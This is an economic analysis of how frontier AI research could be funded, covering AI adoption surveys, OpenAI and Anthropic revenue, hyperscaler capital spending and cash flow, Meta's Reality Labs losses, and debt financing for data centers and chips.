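The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about their use of AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said they had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, which immediately raised the measured rate. On the new question, the rate rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in the survey that ended on October 4, 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

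Most businesses are small, so a count of businesses is a poor measure of adoption among the large employers that could become heavy users. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, broke the results down by firm size, averaging six surveys at a time. The rate was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% among those with 20 to 49.

Other sources report much higher rates. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026. Its data come from Ramp, a provider of company cards and expense software whose customers are probably quicker than most to buy new software. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States,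 Britain, Germany and Australia.

The executives' answers in that survey also suggest shallow use. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. In a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms likewise said that AI had not changed their total employment. Both surveys predate most of the 2026 growth in revenue, so newer ones might show heavier use or larger effects.

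On the Census measure, the share of businesses using AI grew by about 40% in eleven months, while the combined quarterly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew more than fivefold in a year. Much of the difference must come from existing users spending more, and some of the rest comes from sales to consumers and sales outside the United States.

Revenue could grow so much while most firms noticed no gain in productivity because it was still small relative to the economy. In the third quarter the two labs were earning about $108 billion a year between them, or about a third of one percent of an American economy that produces roughly $30 trillion. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years. A gain of that size across the American economy would be worth about $420 billion a year. AI companies could capture only part of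 it, but even a gain that most workers would hardly notice could justify several times what businesses were paying in 2026.

### Have the early users bought most of what they need?

Someone who expects AI to spread slowly can accept these figures and still think the money will run short. Programmers were unusually easy customers because their work is text, a computer can test much of it, and they like new tools. Once software firms have given AI all the work it can do, a lab will have to sell to hospitals, insurers and factories, where Kapoor and Narayanan expect adoption to take decades. On this view, revenue is rising steeply in 2026 but will soon flatten, so extrapolating from it is a mistake.

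Anthropic's third quarter fits that prediction in some ways. Growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47%, and the dollar increase fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Existing customers also can't keep increasing their spending ninefold every year. The company said in its prospectus that it did not expect comparable growth to continue, and that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all." Companies have to list such risks when they sell shares, so the warning is weak evidence about what managers expected.

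The rest of the evidence points to competition more than saturation. While Anthropic's growth slowed, OpenAI's sped up. Their combined revenue was about $10.4 billion, $18.3 billion and $27.0 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. OpenAI's first-quarter figure is estimated from its later growth. Combined revenue rose by $7.8 billion in the second quarter and $8.7 billion in the third, even though percentage growth fell from 75% to 48%. OpenAI's business sales doubled in the same three months, which would be unlikely if programmers and other early users had already bought most of what they needed.

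In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also blamed competition for the slower quarter, citing an impressive new OpenAI model and customers' dislike of several Claude models. He mentioned claims that usage is seasonally weak at that time of year, and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

Anthropic's slow quarter was also slow only compared with the two before it. Revenue grew 47%, almost the same rate as in the last quarter of 2025, although it was by then more than eight times as large. The run rate kept rising after the quarter ended. Sacra puts it at $65 billion in July, and Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reported that it had reached $81 billion in the company's November filing, an increase of about 25% in roughly three months. At that pace, revenue would grow about 2.4 times in a year, much slower than in early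 2026 but still faster than almost any large company has managed.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) raised the related possibility that businesses would push back against the cost of AI. Over the next quarter, Anthropic's sales rose by almost half and OpenAI's business sales doubled. Some firms may well have cut back, but others increased their spending by more.

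None of this rules out saturation in 2027 or 2028. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in twelve months, and another year of growth at the same rate would take it to about 150,000. Eventually there will be few large firms with a lot of code to write left to sign up. The obvious source of growth will then be the office workers whose employers spend less than $75 a month on AI for each of them. The saturation argument will be much stronger if that spending stays low after agents have become good at ordinary office work.

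### Customers who live on investors' money

Some of the labs' customers are startups that lose money themselves. A startup might raise venture capital, spend it on Claude or GPT, and sell its own coding tool for less than the models cost. The lab records a sale, but an investor has paid for part of it. If investors lost faith in AI, the startup would cut its spending on models just as the lab's own funding became harder to get.

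There seems to be no public figure for how much of the labs' revenue comes from customers spending investors' money, but the accounts allow a rough stress test. If Anthropic's five largest customers had all been funded entirely by investors and had stopped buying, the company would have lost about $3.6 billion of its third-quarter revenue and kept $13.4 billion, still more than its whole compute bill of $9.9 billion. It would have made a large operating loss, though the savings from no longer serving those customers would have reduced it.

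That test could be too mild, because many of the other 11,900 large customers may also be startups. It could also be too harsh, because each of those five is large enough that it probably has sales of its own and would replace only part of its use of Claude with something cheaper. Such customers can reduce their dependence on Anthropic even while investors are still funding them generously, as the company behind Cursor did when it built its own coding model on a freely available one from Moonshot, a Chinese lab.

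OpenAI's revenue is safer from this danger because consumers supply half of it and pay with their own money. Anthropic's subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in nine months, and much of that must also come from individuals and established firms. The objection is strongest for Anthropic's usage revenue from software companies, which is the part that grew fastest.

### Will competition drive prices down?

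Customers can switch between models easily, and several labs sell models of similar quality. Chinese labs also release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, so hosting companies can offer them for little more than the cost of the chips. In most industries, this kind of competition pushes prices down toward costs. If that happened in AI, a lab could have many users and still have no money left for research.

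Prices are falling. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. After a cut of that size, customers have to run about 67% more tasks for the lab to earn as much as before.

So far, usage has grown more than enough to offset price cuts. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so growth in usage, together with any shift toward more expensive models, must have added about $6 billion. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), OpenAI's revenue also jumped after aggressive price cuts, although new models and a push into agents contributed.

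Lower prices threaten profit more than revenue. Every extra task uses computing power, so a lab that doubles its usage to keep revenue steady has higher compute costs and no extra revenue to cover them. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew to $10.9 billion in a quarter of record revenue. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, mainly because it paid more for short-term compute. If its prices had also been 15% lower, with the same usage, it would have lost another $2.5 billion in the quarter, about half of what it was plausibly spending on research compute.

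The objection about prices is therefore the most serious for research funding. Price cuts have already cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in a single quarter, while saturation is still mostly a forecast and nobody can say how large the investor-funded share is. A price war could also reduce research funding even if every firm in the world used AI daily.

### How much research could heavy users pay for?

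In late 2026, Anthropic had revenue of about $68 billion a year and was plausibly spending about $20 billion a year on research compute, while roughly breaking even. That makes about $3.40 of revenue for each dollar of research compute. If the ratio stayed the same, the research bills projected earlier would require these revenues after three years:

| Yearly growth in research spending | Research bill after three years | Revenue needed | Revenue needed per programmer |
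|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $67.5 billion | $230 billion | $11,500 |
| 2 times | $160 billion | $540 billion | $27,000 |
| 4 times | $1,280 billion | $4,300 billion | $217,000 |

The last column assumes, for illustration, that the whole sum came from the employers of 20 million professional programmers. Employers could plausibly pay $11,500 a year for each programmer if AI did a large part of the work, because $11,500 is a small fraction of a programmer's pay in a rich country. To justify $27,000, AI would have to replace a good deal of hiring. At $217,000, AI would cost more than most programmers, so revenue from programming alone could not fund research that grows fourfold a year.

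These figures cover one lab's needs, but several labs would be competing for the same customers. Two labs of Anthropic's size, each growing its research by 1.5 times a year, would together need $23,000 per programmer. Some of that money would have to come from heavy users in law, finance, security and scientific research. Several professions would therefore have to adopt AI, but that is still far from the slow reorganization of the whole economy that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. Most firms wouldn't have to use AI for more than an hour or two a week.

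Fourfold growth would require revenue of $4.3 trillion, about one seventh of what the American economy produces in a year. No narrow group of customers could pay that much. If research spending kept growing that fast for three years, either AI would have spread through much of the economy or somebody other than customers would be paying.

So the fourth premise holds for the fastest growth in research spending but not for moderate growth. Slow adoption among ordinary firms did not stop Anthropic from paying for its research out of sales in early 2026, and it need not stop a lab from expanding that research several times over. But a lab that relies on a few thousand customers can lose revenue quickly. An analyst quoted by Morningstar called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual." At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had contracted to pay it $13.8 billion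 that it had not yet counted as revenue, which is less than its revenue for the third quarter. Its own commitments to buy compute run for many years.

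## Can the largest technology companies pay from their existing profits?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were very profitable before companies began selling chatbots. They are known as *hyperscalers*, companies that run very large data centers, usually to rent out computing as a cloud service. Alphabet and Meta also own frontier labs, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. The four companies' profits from advertising, online shopping and office software might pay for training however slowly AI spreads.

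### Profits from older businesses

Meta depends least on selling AI. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth*, 2026). Facebook, Instagram and its other apps made an operating profit of $17.1 billion (杨, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, 2026). Without a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with American state attorneys general, the apps would have made about $27 billion.

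Alphabet earns most of its money from search, advertising and YouTube. *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* (정, 2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, reports an operating profit of $40.6 billion for the same quarter, including $11.1 billion from the cloud business. The other $29.5 billion remained after Alphabet had paid for its research, including Google DeepMind's.

Amazon relies much more on its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported operating profit of $17.8 billion from AWS and $10.3 billion from its retail divisions. Microsoft had an operating profit of $45.9 billion on revenue of $92.3 billion. Its cloud platform, Azure, supplied 36% of the revenue, and much of the rest came from software such as Office and Windows.

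Some cloud profits would remain if demand for AI disappeared, because businesses also rent computers to run websites and store records. AI also earns money within the technology companies' older businesses. Instagram chooses posts and advertisements using large transformers, the same basic design as language models. Epoch AI describes these systems as very effective at keeping people on the app. Meta can therefore profit from AI chips without selling AI. This gives it a good reason to buy chips for choosing advertisements, but less reason to train the world's most capable language model.

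Alphabet's search profits could become less secure if people ask chatbots instead of searching. Clicks on Google's advertisements grew by 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). One slower quarter doesn't show that chatbots caused the slowdown. But if chatbots do threaten search, their slow adoption would protect the profits Alphabet needs to pay for its research.

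### Where the cash went in 2026

In the latest accounts, three of the four companies spent more on capex than their operations brought in as cash (*operating cash flow*).

| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | July–September 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
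| Amazon | 12 months to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |
| Microsoft | July–September 2026 | More than its cash capex | $45.2 billion, including leases | Positive |

Alphabet's operating cash flow comes from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), which gives capex as 121% of it. Amazon's capex is the difference between its reported cash flows, net of proceeds from sales and incentives. 财联社, a Chinese financial news service, reported in *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) that Microsoft still had positive free cash flow.

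Amazon's operating cash flow rose by $37.6 billion, or 29%, in a year, but its spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion.

The four companies' capex was about $410 billion in 2025, and they planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026:

- Amazon planned $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, notes that this includes robots and satellites.
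- Alphabet planned $195 billion to $205 billion, according to S&P Global (2026).
- Microsoft planned about $170 billion (Herrera 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).
- Meta planned $135 billion to $145 billion (EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*, 2026).

Some of the increase in spending pays for higher prices. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion it expected to spend in 2026 to more expensive components (Huamani, 2026, *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*). It later lowered its spending plan, mostly because of an accounting change.

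Alphabet's deficit was likely to grow. Rijo calculated that the company had to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan. If operations brought in the same amount of cash as in the third quarter, free cash flow would be between −$21 billion and −$31 billion. The holiday season usually raises advertising revenue, so the deficit could be smaller.

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected free cash flow to stay positive through the fiscal year that ends in June 2027. The company's third-quarter capex was lower than analysts had forecast, partly because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late.

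By late 2026, the older businesses were still making large profits, but the companies as a group had no cash left after capex. Amazon and Alphabet both expected to spend more in 2027. Unless their operating cash flow grows very quickly, they will have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

### A research budget of $20 billion

A research budget of $20 billion a year would be about twice Anthropic's R&D expense for the first half of 2026. It would be less than 3% of the $740 billion the four companies could spend on capex in 2026, and about 10% of Alphabet's planned capex.

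These percentages slightly understate the cost of research, because Anthropic pays for rented computers as it uses them, while a hyperscaler has to buy its chips and buildings upfront. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

OpenAI's figures for 2025 allow a rough conversion from rent to construction cost. It paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing that year while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. That is about $13 billion per gigawatt of average capacity. At that price, $20 billion would rent about 1.5 gigawatts for a year, and building that much capacity would cost about $58 billion. This is 8% of the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026, and the equipment would last for several years.

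On either measure, these companies could afford to continue frontier research at its late-2026 scale. It is harder to say whether they would do so without customers, because the $740 billion they were spending was not all for research.

### Data centers built for customers

Google has said that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and also runs Google's own models for firms. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's share, including the computing used to serve its models, is slightly less than half of Google's total. Meta divided its AI computing about evenly between frontier models and systems that recommend posts and advertisements, according to outside estimates from mid-2025, but it may have shifted more to frontier models since then.

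Most of Amazon's capex is for AWS, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a report on the company's October call with analysts. Microsoft put about 75% of its capex into short-lived equipment such as chips, up from half a year earlier. 财联社 interpreted the change as a preference for equipment that can earn revenue quickly.

Customers have promised to pay for much of this capacity. AWS had a backlog of $578 billion in signed orders, and Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted business revenue that it had yet to recognize, according to its *FY27 Q1* earnings release. But some of the biggest customers are AI labs. Anthropic alone has committed to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion through May 2033, whether or not it uses the computers. If slow adoption left labs unable to pay, these contracts would be worth much less, and the hyperscalers' stakes in some of those labs would lose value too.

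So the companies would build far less if demand from AI customers dried up. They couldn't stop immediately, because they have already committed to future spending. Alphabet's filing, for example, lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that extend past 2031. A company that has promised to pay for equipment may have to accept it even if no customer wants to rent it.

A fall in customer demand would help research in one way, though, because it would leave the companies with many idle chips, and running a chip costs much less than buying one. At Epoch AI's figure of $0.9 billion per gigawatt, operating the 1.5 gigawatts in the example above would cost about $1.4 billion a year. A company could run a research program of Anthropic's size for that amount plus salaries, until its chips became too old to compete.

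### What could each company spend on training alone?

This rough estimate assumes that the companies lose all of their cloud profits, which is much worse than AI revenue ceasing to grow. If they also go back to buying only enough equipment to replace what wears out, their operating profit after tax is approximately their free cash flow, because operating profit already subtracts depreciation, the yearly charge for that wear. The estimate also assumes a 20% tax rate and that each company spends between a quarter and a half of its after-tax profit on extra training.

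| Company | Yearly operating profit without cloud | After 20% tax | A quarter of that | Half of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $118 billion | $94 billion | $24 billion | $47 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | $94 billion | $24 billion | $47 billion |
| Meta | $92 billion | $73 billion | $18 billion | $37 billion |
| Amazon | $41 billion | $33 billion | $8 billion | $16 billion |

These figures are third-quarter 2026 results multiplied by four. Meta's exclude the settlement charge. Microsoft doesn't publish Azure's profit, so the estimate assumes that Azure earns 36% of Microsoft's profit, the same as its share of revenue.

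Alphabet, Microsoft and probably Meta could each pay for a $20 billion research budget this way and still have positive free cash flow. They could also increase that budget for a while. If research costs grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, they would reach $45 billion after two years, just under half of Alphabet's after-tax profit in the table, and $67.5 billion after three years, more than 70% of it. If costs doubled each year, they would reach $80 billion after two years, or 85% of that profit, and exceed it after three years at $160 billion. If costs quadrupled each year, they would exceed it after two years.

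The estimate is cautious because it excludes profits from ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and it treats the entire training budget as an addition to the companies' existing research spending. But it assumes the companies could escape their commitments to buy equipment. If they couldn't, those payments would come out of the same cash for several years.

A company with enough money to train frontier models may still lack a leading lab. Epoch AI says it knows little about the size of Amazon's and Microsoft's own frontier efforts. If Amazon or Microsoft wanted to replace the labs that rent computing power from it, it might have to hire their researchers or buy the labs.

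### Why executives accept the losses

Hyperscaler executives say that investing too little in AI is riskier than investing too much. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater, partly because Alphabet could find other uses for surplus infrastructure. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but being late to superintelligence would be worse.

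Pichai's point about other uses applies well to buildings and power connections, which last for decades, but much less well to chips, which soon become outdated. Servers made up about 60% of Alphabet's planned 2026 capital expenditure.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, made a more commercial case in October 2026. He called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said that Amazon had to invest to keep its lead and could afford to. He expected AWS to grow by about 40% in each of the next two years and to bring in $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. From its current rate of $184 billion a year, AWS would reach about $1 trillion in five years at 40% annual growth, or in ten years at 18%.

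Slow adoption would undermine Jassy's argument, which depends on customers. Zuckerberg's could still hold after years of weak sales, because it depends on a belief that superintelligence is coming and that arriving second would be very damaging. But executives who have already decided to spend the money have good reason to describe caution as the bigger risk, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would do after several years of losses. Whether the spending continued would also depend on who could overrule them.

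### Who can stop the spending?

Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta through special shares that carry ten votes each. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have similar shares and have long held a narrow majority of the votes between them. Other shareholders can complain or sell, but they can't replace the board against the founders' wishes.

At Amazon and Microsoft, each share carries one vote, and shareholders elect the directors every year. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, owns less than a tenth of the company. If AI spending went badly enough, large investors could vote out the directors who approved it.

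Founder control does not explain which companies spent most aggressively in 2026. Amazon has no controlling founder, yet its capex exceeded its operating cash flow by about 25% over a year. The excess was 21% at Alphabet and 6% at Meta in the third quarter. Shareholders mostly tolerate heavy spending while a business grows as fast as AWS. Founder control would matter more if such growth stopped, because Zuckerberg, Page and Brin could keep spending after other investors had lost patience.

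### Reality Labs, a test of Meta's patience

Meta has already paid for years of expensive research on products with few customers. Its Reality Labs division makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. Meta's annual reports show that the division had operating losses of about $10 billion in 2021, $14 billion in 2022, $16 billion in 2023, $18 billion in 2024 and $19 billion in 2025, for a total of about $77 billion. Meta expected the division to lose another $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026, which would bring the total to about $95 billion.

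Reality Labs' sales remained small. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $443 million and an operating loss of $4.1 billion, more than nine times its revenue.

Shareholders objected to Meta's headset spending, and its stock lost almost two thirds of its value in 2022, when they were also worried about weak advertising. Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs that November, but Reality Labs, the headset division, lost more money in each of the next three years. Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta, and few chief executives without it could have kept spending this way.

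The division's yearly loss is almost as large as the $20 billion research budget. Meta, which its founder controls, has therefore spent about that much each year, for several years, on a technology that most people didn't adopt. This is the best evidence that it could do the same for AI.

Reality Labs' losses are weaker evidence that Meta would pay for rapid growth, because they grew by about 17% a year between 2021 and 2025, far slower than the slowest of the three growth rates for AI research. Meta could also afford them because its advertising business was expanding throughout that period. Its willingness to fund the losses had limits, since it expects to reduce them to about $15 billion in 2027, roughly a fifth less than in 2026. But by then Meta also needed cash for AI, so the cut may reflect a new priority more than pressure from shareholders.

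### How share prices reacted in 2026

Investors often sold after the companies announced large spending plans or cash deficits, though they rewarded Microsoft for holding its plan steady.

| Month | Company | Capex or cash news | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Alphabet | Raised its 2026 plan by $15 billion | Fell 5.7% relative to the market |
| July | Microsoft | Left its plan unchanged | Rose about 9% after hours |
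| October | Meta | Raised the low end of its plan; negative free cash flow | Fell |
| October | Alphabet | Record quarterly capex; negative free cash flow | Fell 12.6% in a day |
| October | Microsoft | Spent less than analysts expected | Rose about 2.5% after hours |
| October | Amazon | Kept its plan; $42.4 billion outflow over a year | Fell 7% after hours |

The July figure for Alphabet comes from FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*, an automated summary of company results. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) cites estimates that Alphabet lost between $480 billion and $511 billion in market value on October 29.

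Capex was only part of the news on those days. Alphabet also missed revenue and earnings forecasts in October, and paper losses on its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic made the earnings look worse. Amazon's sales were below forecasts too, while Microsoft beat analysts' expectations in both July and October. Six announcements are too few to separate these effects. Still, strong AI sales didn't always prevent a fall in the share price. Alphabet's shares fell even though its cloud revenue had doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

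A lower share price does not directly reduce a company's cash, but it makes selling new shares more expensive for existing owners. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter. A lower price also makes shares less useful for paying researchers. The fall in share price in July did not change Alphabet's plans, and its capex reached a record in the next quarter.

If investors forced a cut, the companies could save far more by building fewer data centers for customers than by ending frontier research. Alphabet could have raised its third-quarter free cash flow to zero by cutting capex by 18%. Over a full year at that pace, the cut would be about $36 billion, leaving about $169 billion in capex.

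## How far can borrowing replace revenue?

Lenders could cover the hyperscalers' cash deficits for years and help the labs pay for the computing they have promised to buy. But a company that borrows to train AI still needs revenue, from AI or something else, by the time the loan is due.

### Why the life of a chip matters

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 8% interest and repays it in equal yearly amounts. Each payment is:

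*loan × rate ÷ (1 − (1 + rate)⁻ⁿ)*

Here *n* is the number of years. The company pays about $2.5 billion a year over five years, or about $1.2 billion a year over fifteen. The longer loan costs more in total ($17.5 billion against $12.5 billion), but the company needs less than half as much revenue in any one year.

Lenders rarely want a loan to outlast the asset behind it. A fifteen-year loan is reasonable for a building, but not for chips, which soon become outdated. If lenders expected chips to be worth little after three years, the payment would rise to $3.9 billion a year. A lower interest rate helps much less than longer-lived chips. At 6% instead of 8%, the five-year payment falls by only about 5%.

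These sums cover only the loan payments. If a lab has half its revenue left after paying for electricity, staff and its other costs, it needs annual sales of $5 billion to make the payments on the five-year loan, or about $2.3 billion for the fifteen-year loan.

### Bonds that the whole company repays

The simplest way for a large company to borrow is to sell bonds, which are loans to the company itself that it can repay from any of its businesses. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and can repay them from advertising even if nobody uses its AI models. Such a company can keep borrowing despite slow AI adoption until its older business weakens or its debts become very large.

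Credit rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Many insurers and pension funds buy mostly *investment-grade* debt, the safer part of the scale, so a good rating gives a company access to much more money. According to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI has no rating from the major agencies, which makes its borrowing expensive.

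OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. If it borrowed the whole $85 billion at 8% for five years, it would owe about $21 billion a year, or a fifth of the $105 billion in revenue it forecast for 2027. As an unrated company, it would probably pay more than 8%. OpenAI also told investors in July that its free cash flow would total −$278 billion from 2026 to 2030, so it would have to start repaying its first loans while it still needed new ones.

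### Meta's Hyperion data center

A company can also borrow through a *special-purpose vehicle*, a separate company that owns an asset and carries the debt on it, so that the debt stays off the sponsor's balance sheet. Meta used one for Hyperion, a data center campus in Louisiana. Meta (2025) described the arrangement when it closed:

1. Meta put land and unfinished construction into a joint venture. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns 20%.
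2. Blue Owl's funds paid in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta took out about $3 billion.
3. Bond investors, including the fund manager PIMCO, lent much of the money that Blue Owl's side needed.
4. The venture pays about $27 billion for the buildings, power, cooling and network connections. This excludes the chips.
5. Once the campus is finished, Meta rents all of it. The leases run for four years, and Meta can extend them.

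The vehicle raised more than $27 billion in debt and about $2.5 billion in equity, according to a Bloomberg report reposted by invest24. According to notes on the same site, the debt's interest rate was 2.25 percentage points above that on US government bonds.

Four years of rent would fall far short of repaying that much debt, so lenders needed other security. Meta promised to pay the venture a capped sum if it left during the first 16 years and the campus had lost too much value. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that this guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

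In July 2026, Meta gave more detail about a similar deal with BlackRock for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. The campus will cost about $14 billion, and BlackRock is using $12.5 billion of debt to help pay for its share. Meta guaranteed the campus's value at about $13 billion, an amount that declines over time (Meta, 2026). If Meta left when the guaranteed value was $10 billion and the campus was worth only $6 billion, it would owe the $4 billion difference.

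So Meta can leave these buildings early, but it still bears much of the loss if nobody else wants them. Its lenders are relying more on Meta's advertising profits than on demand for AI. GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, listed Hyperion among the matters it found hardest to judge, because the line between Meta's debt and the venture's is unclear. The listing does not mean EY found an error.

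Meta has also reported $349 billion of commitments that it cannot cancel, mostly for cloud capacity and technical infrastructure, according to BTW Media. That is almost five years of Meta's after-tax profit at its late-2026 rate.

### Loans against chips

A company without Meta's profits has to offer lenders something else. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, borrowed $2.3 billion against its H100s in 2023. In such loans, CoreWeave puts the chips and the customer's contract in a subsidiary. The customer's payments go to the lenders before CoreWeave receives any money, and if the payments stop, the lenders can take the chips.

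CoreWeave's listing documents show that the 2023 loan carried an interest rate 9.62 percentage points above the benchmark for dollar loans. In July 2025 it borrowed $2.6 billion for equipment to serve OpenAI at only 4 points above the benchmark. Lenders had become much more comfortable with chips as security, although the loans against the oldest chips had not yet matured.

The largest loan of this kind pays for chips that Anthropic uses. A special-purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows money, buys racks of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips and profits when more of them are sold, guarantees most of the debt. Epoch AI describes three layers of debt, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* also describes a thin layer of equity that takes losses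 first.

| Layer | Amount | Interest | Guarantee from Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Equity | About $0.8 billion | None fixed | No |

Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion, according to its quarterly report for June 2026. The report refers to Anthropic only as "a customer," but Apollo, which led the lending with Blackstone, named Anthropic when it announced the deal.

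If the vehicle repays each layer in equal amounts over five years, and the A1 layer carries about 5% interest, Anthropic's rent has to cover roughly $8.2 billion a year for a little over one gigawatt of chips. That was 12% of Anthropic's revenue in late 2026. It would have been nearly all of the company's revenue in November 2025, when Anthropic announced the building program that includes these chips and had revenue of less than $9 billion a year.

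The buildings are much easier to pay for. Developers borrowed $15.2 billion to build five data centers for Anthropic with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At 7.75%, the rate on one of the five loans, a fifteen-year loan for one gigawatt of buildings would cost $1.2 billion a year, about a seventh of the yearly payment for the chips.

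Epoch AI treats this nearly $50 billion of debt as a sign that investors will lend against a lab's future revenue. The debt is good evidence that lenders will fund a fast-growing lab, but weaker evidence that they would fund one whose sales had stalled. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion in May, shortly before the lenders announced the chip vehicle. Even then, they lent only $4.5 billion of the $34.5 billion without a guarantee from Broadcom.

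Anthropic can also postpone rent on leased equipment. Under a separate agreement, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to what it owes instead of paying each quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent becomes $1.56 billion after five years.

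### Compute commitments are a kind of debt

A *compute commitment* is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity for years ahead, often payable even if the capacity goes unused. For a lab, this is close to a loan, because the lab can use expensive machines now and owes fixed payments later. One difference is that the lab owes nothing until the supplier delivers the machines.

Reports of Anthropic's total compute commitments range from about $540 billion to $900 billion because they count different contracts. Forlini adds an estimate for future Google chips to a set of signed contracts (*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Tully counts seven large agreements. Sean separates out the minimum payments to the three largest suppliers (*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). EconoTimes reports the latest total, $900.9 billion, from Anthropic's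 November 10 filing (*Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $276 billion (Sean) | Minimum payments to Google ($121 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($45 billion) |
| $542–567 billion (Forlini) | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for Google chips in 2028–2031 |
| $630 billion (Tully) | Seven agreements for computing services and leased equipment |
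| $901 billion (EconoTimes) | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, through 2045 |

Anthropic left the estimate for Google chips out of its own table of obligations. With that estimate, the total would pass $1 trillion.

The date of each count matters too, because Anthropic was signing contracts very quickly. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that at the end of June, Anthropic had $266 billion of purchase commitments and $321 billion of leases that had not yet started. Anthropic added about $245 billion of minimum obligations after that. Some of these categories overlap, so adding them gives only a rough total.

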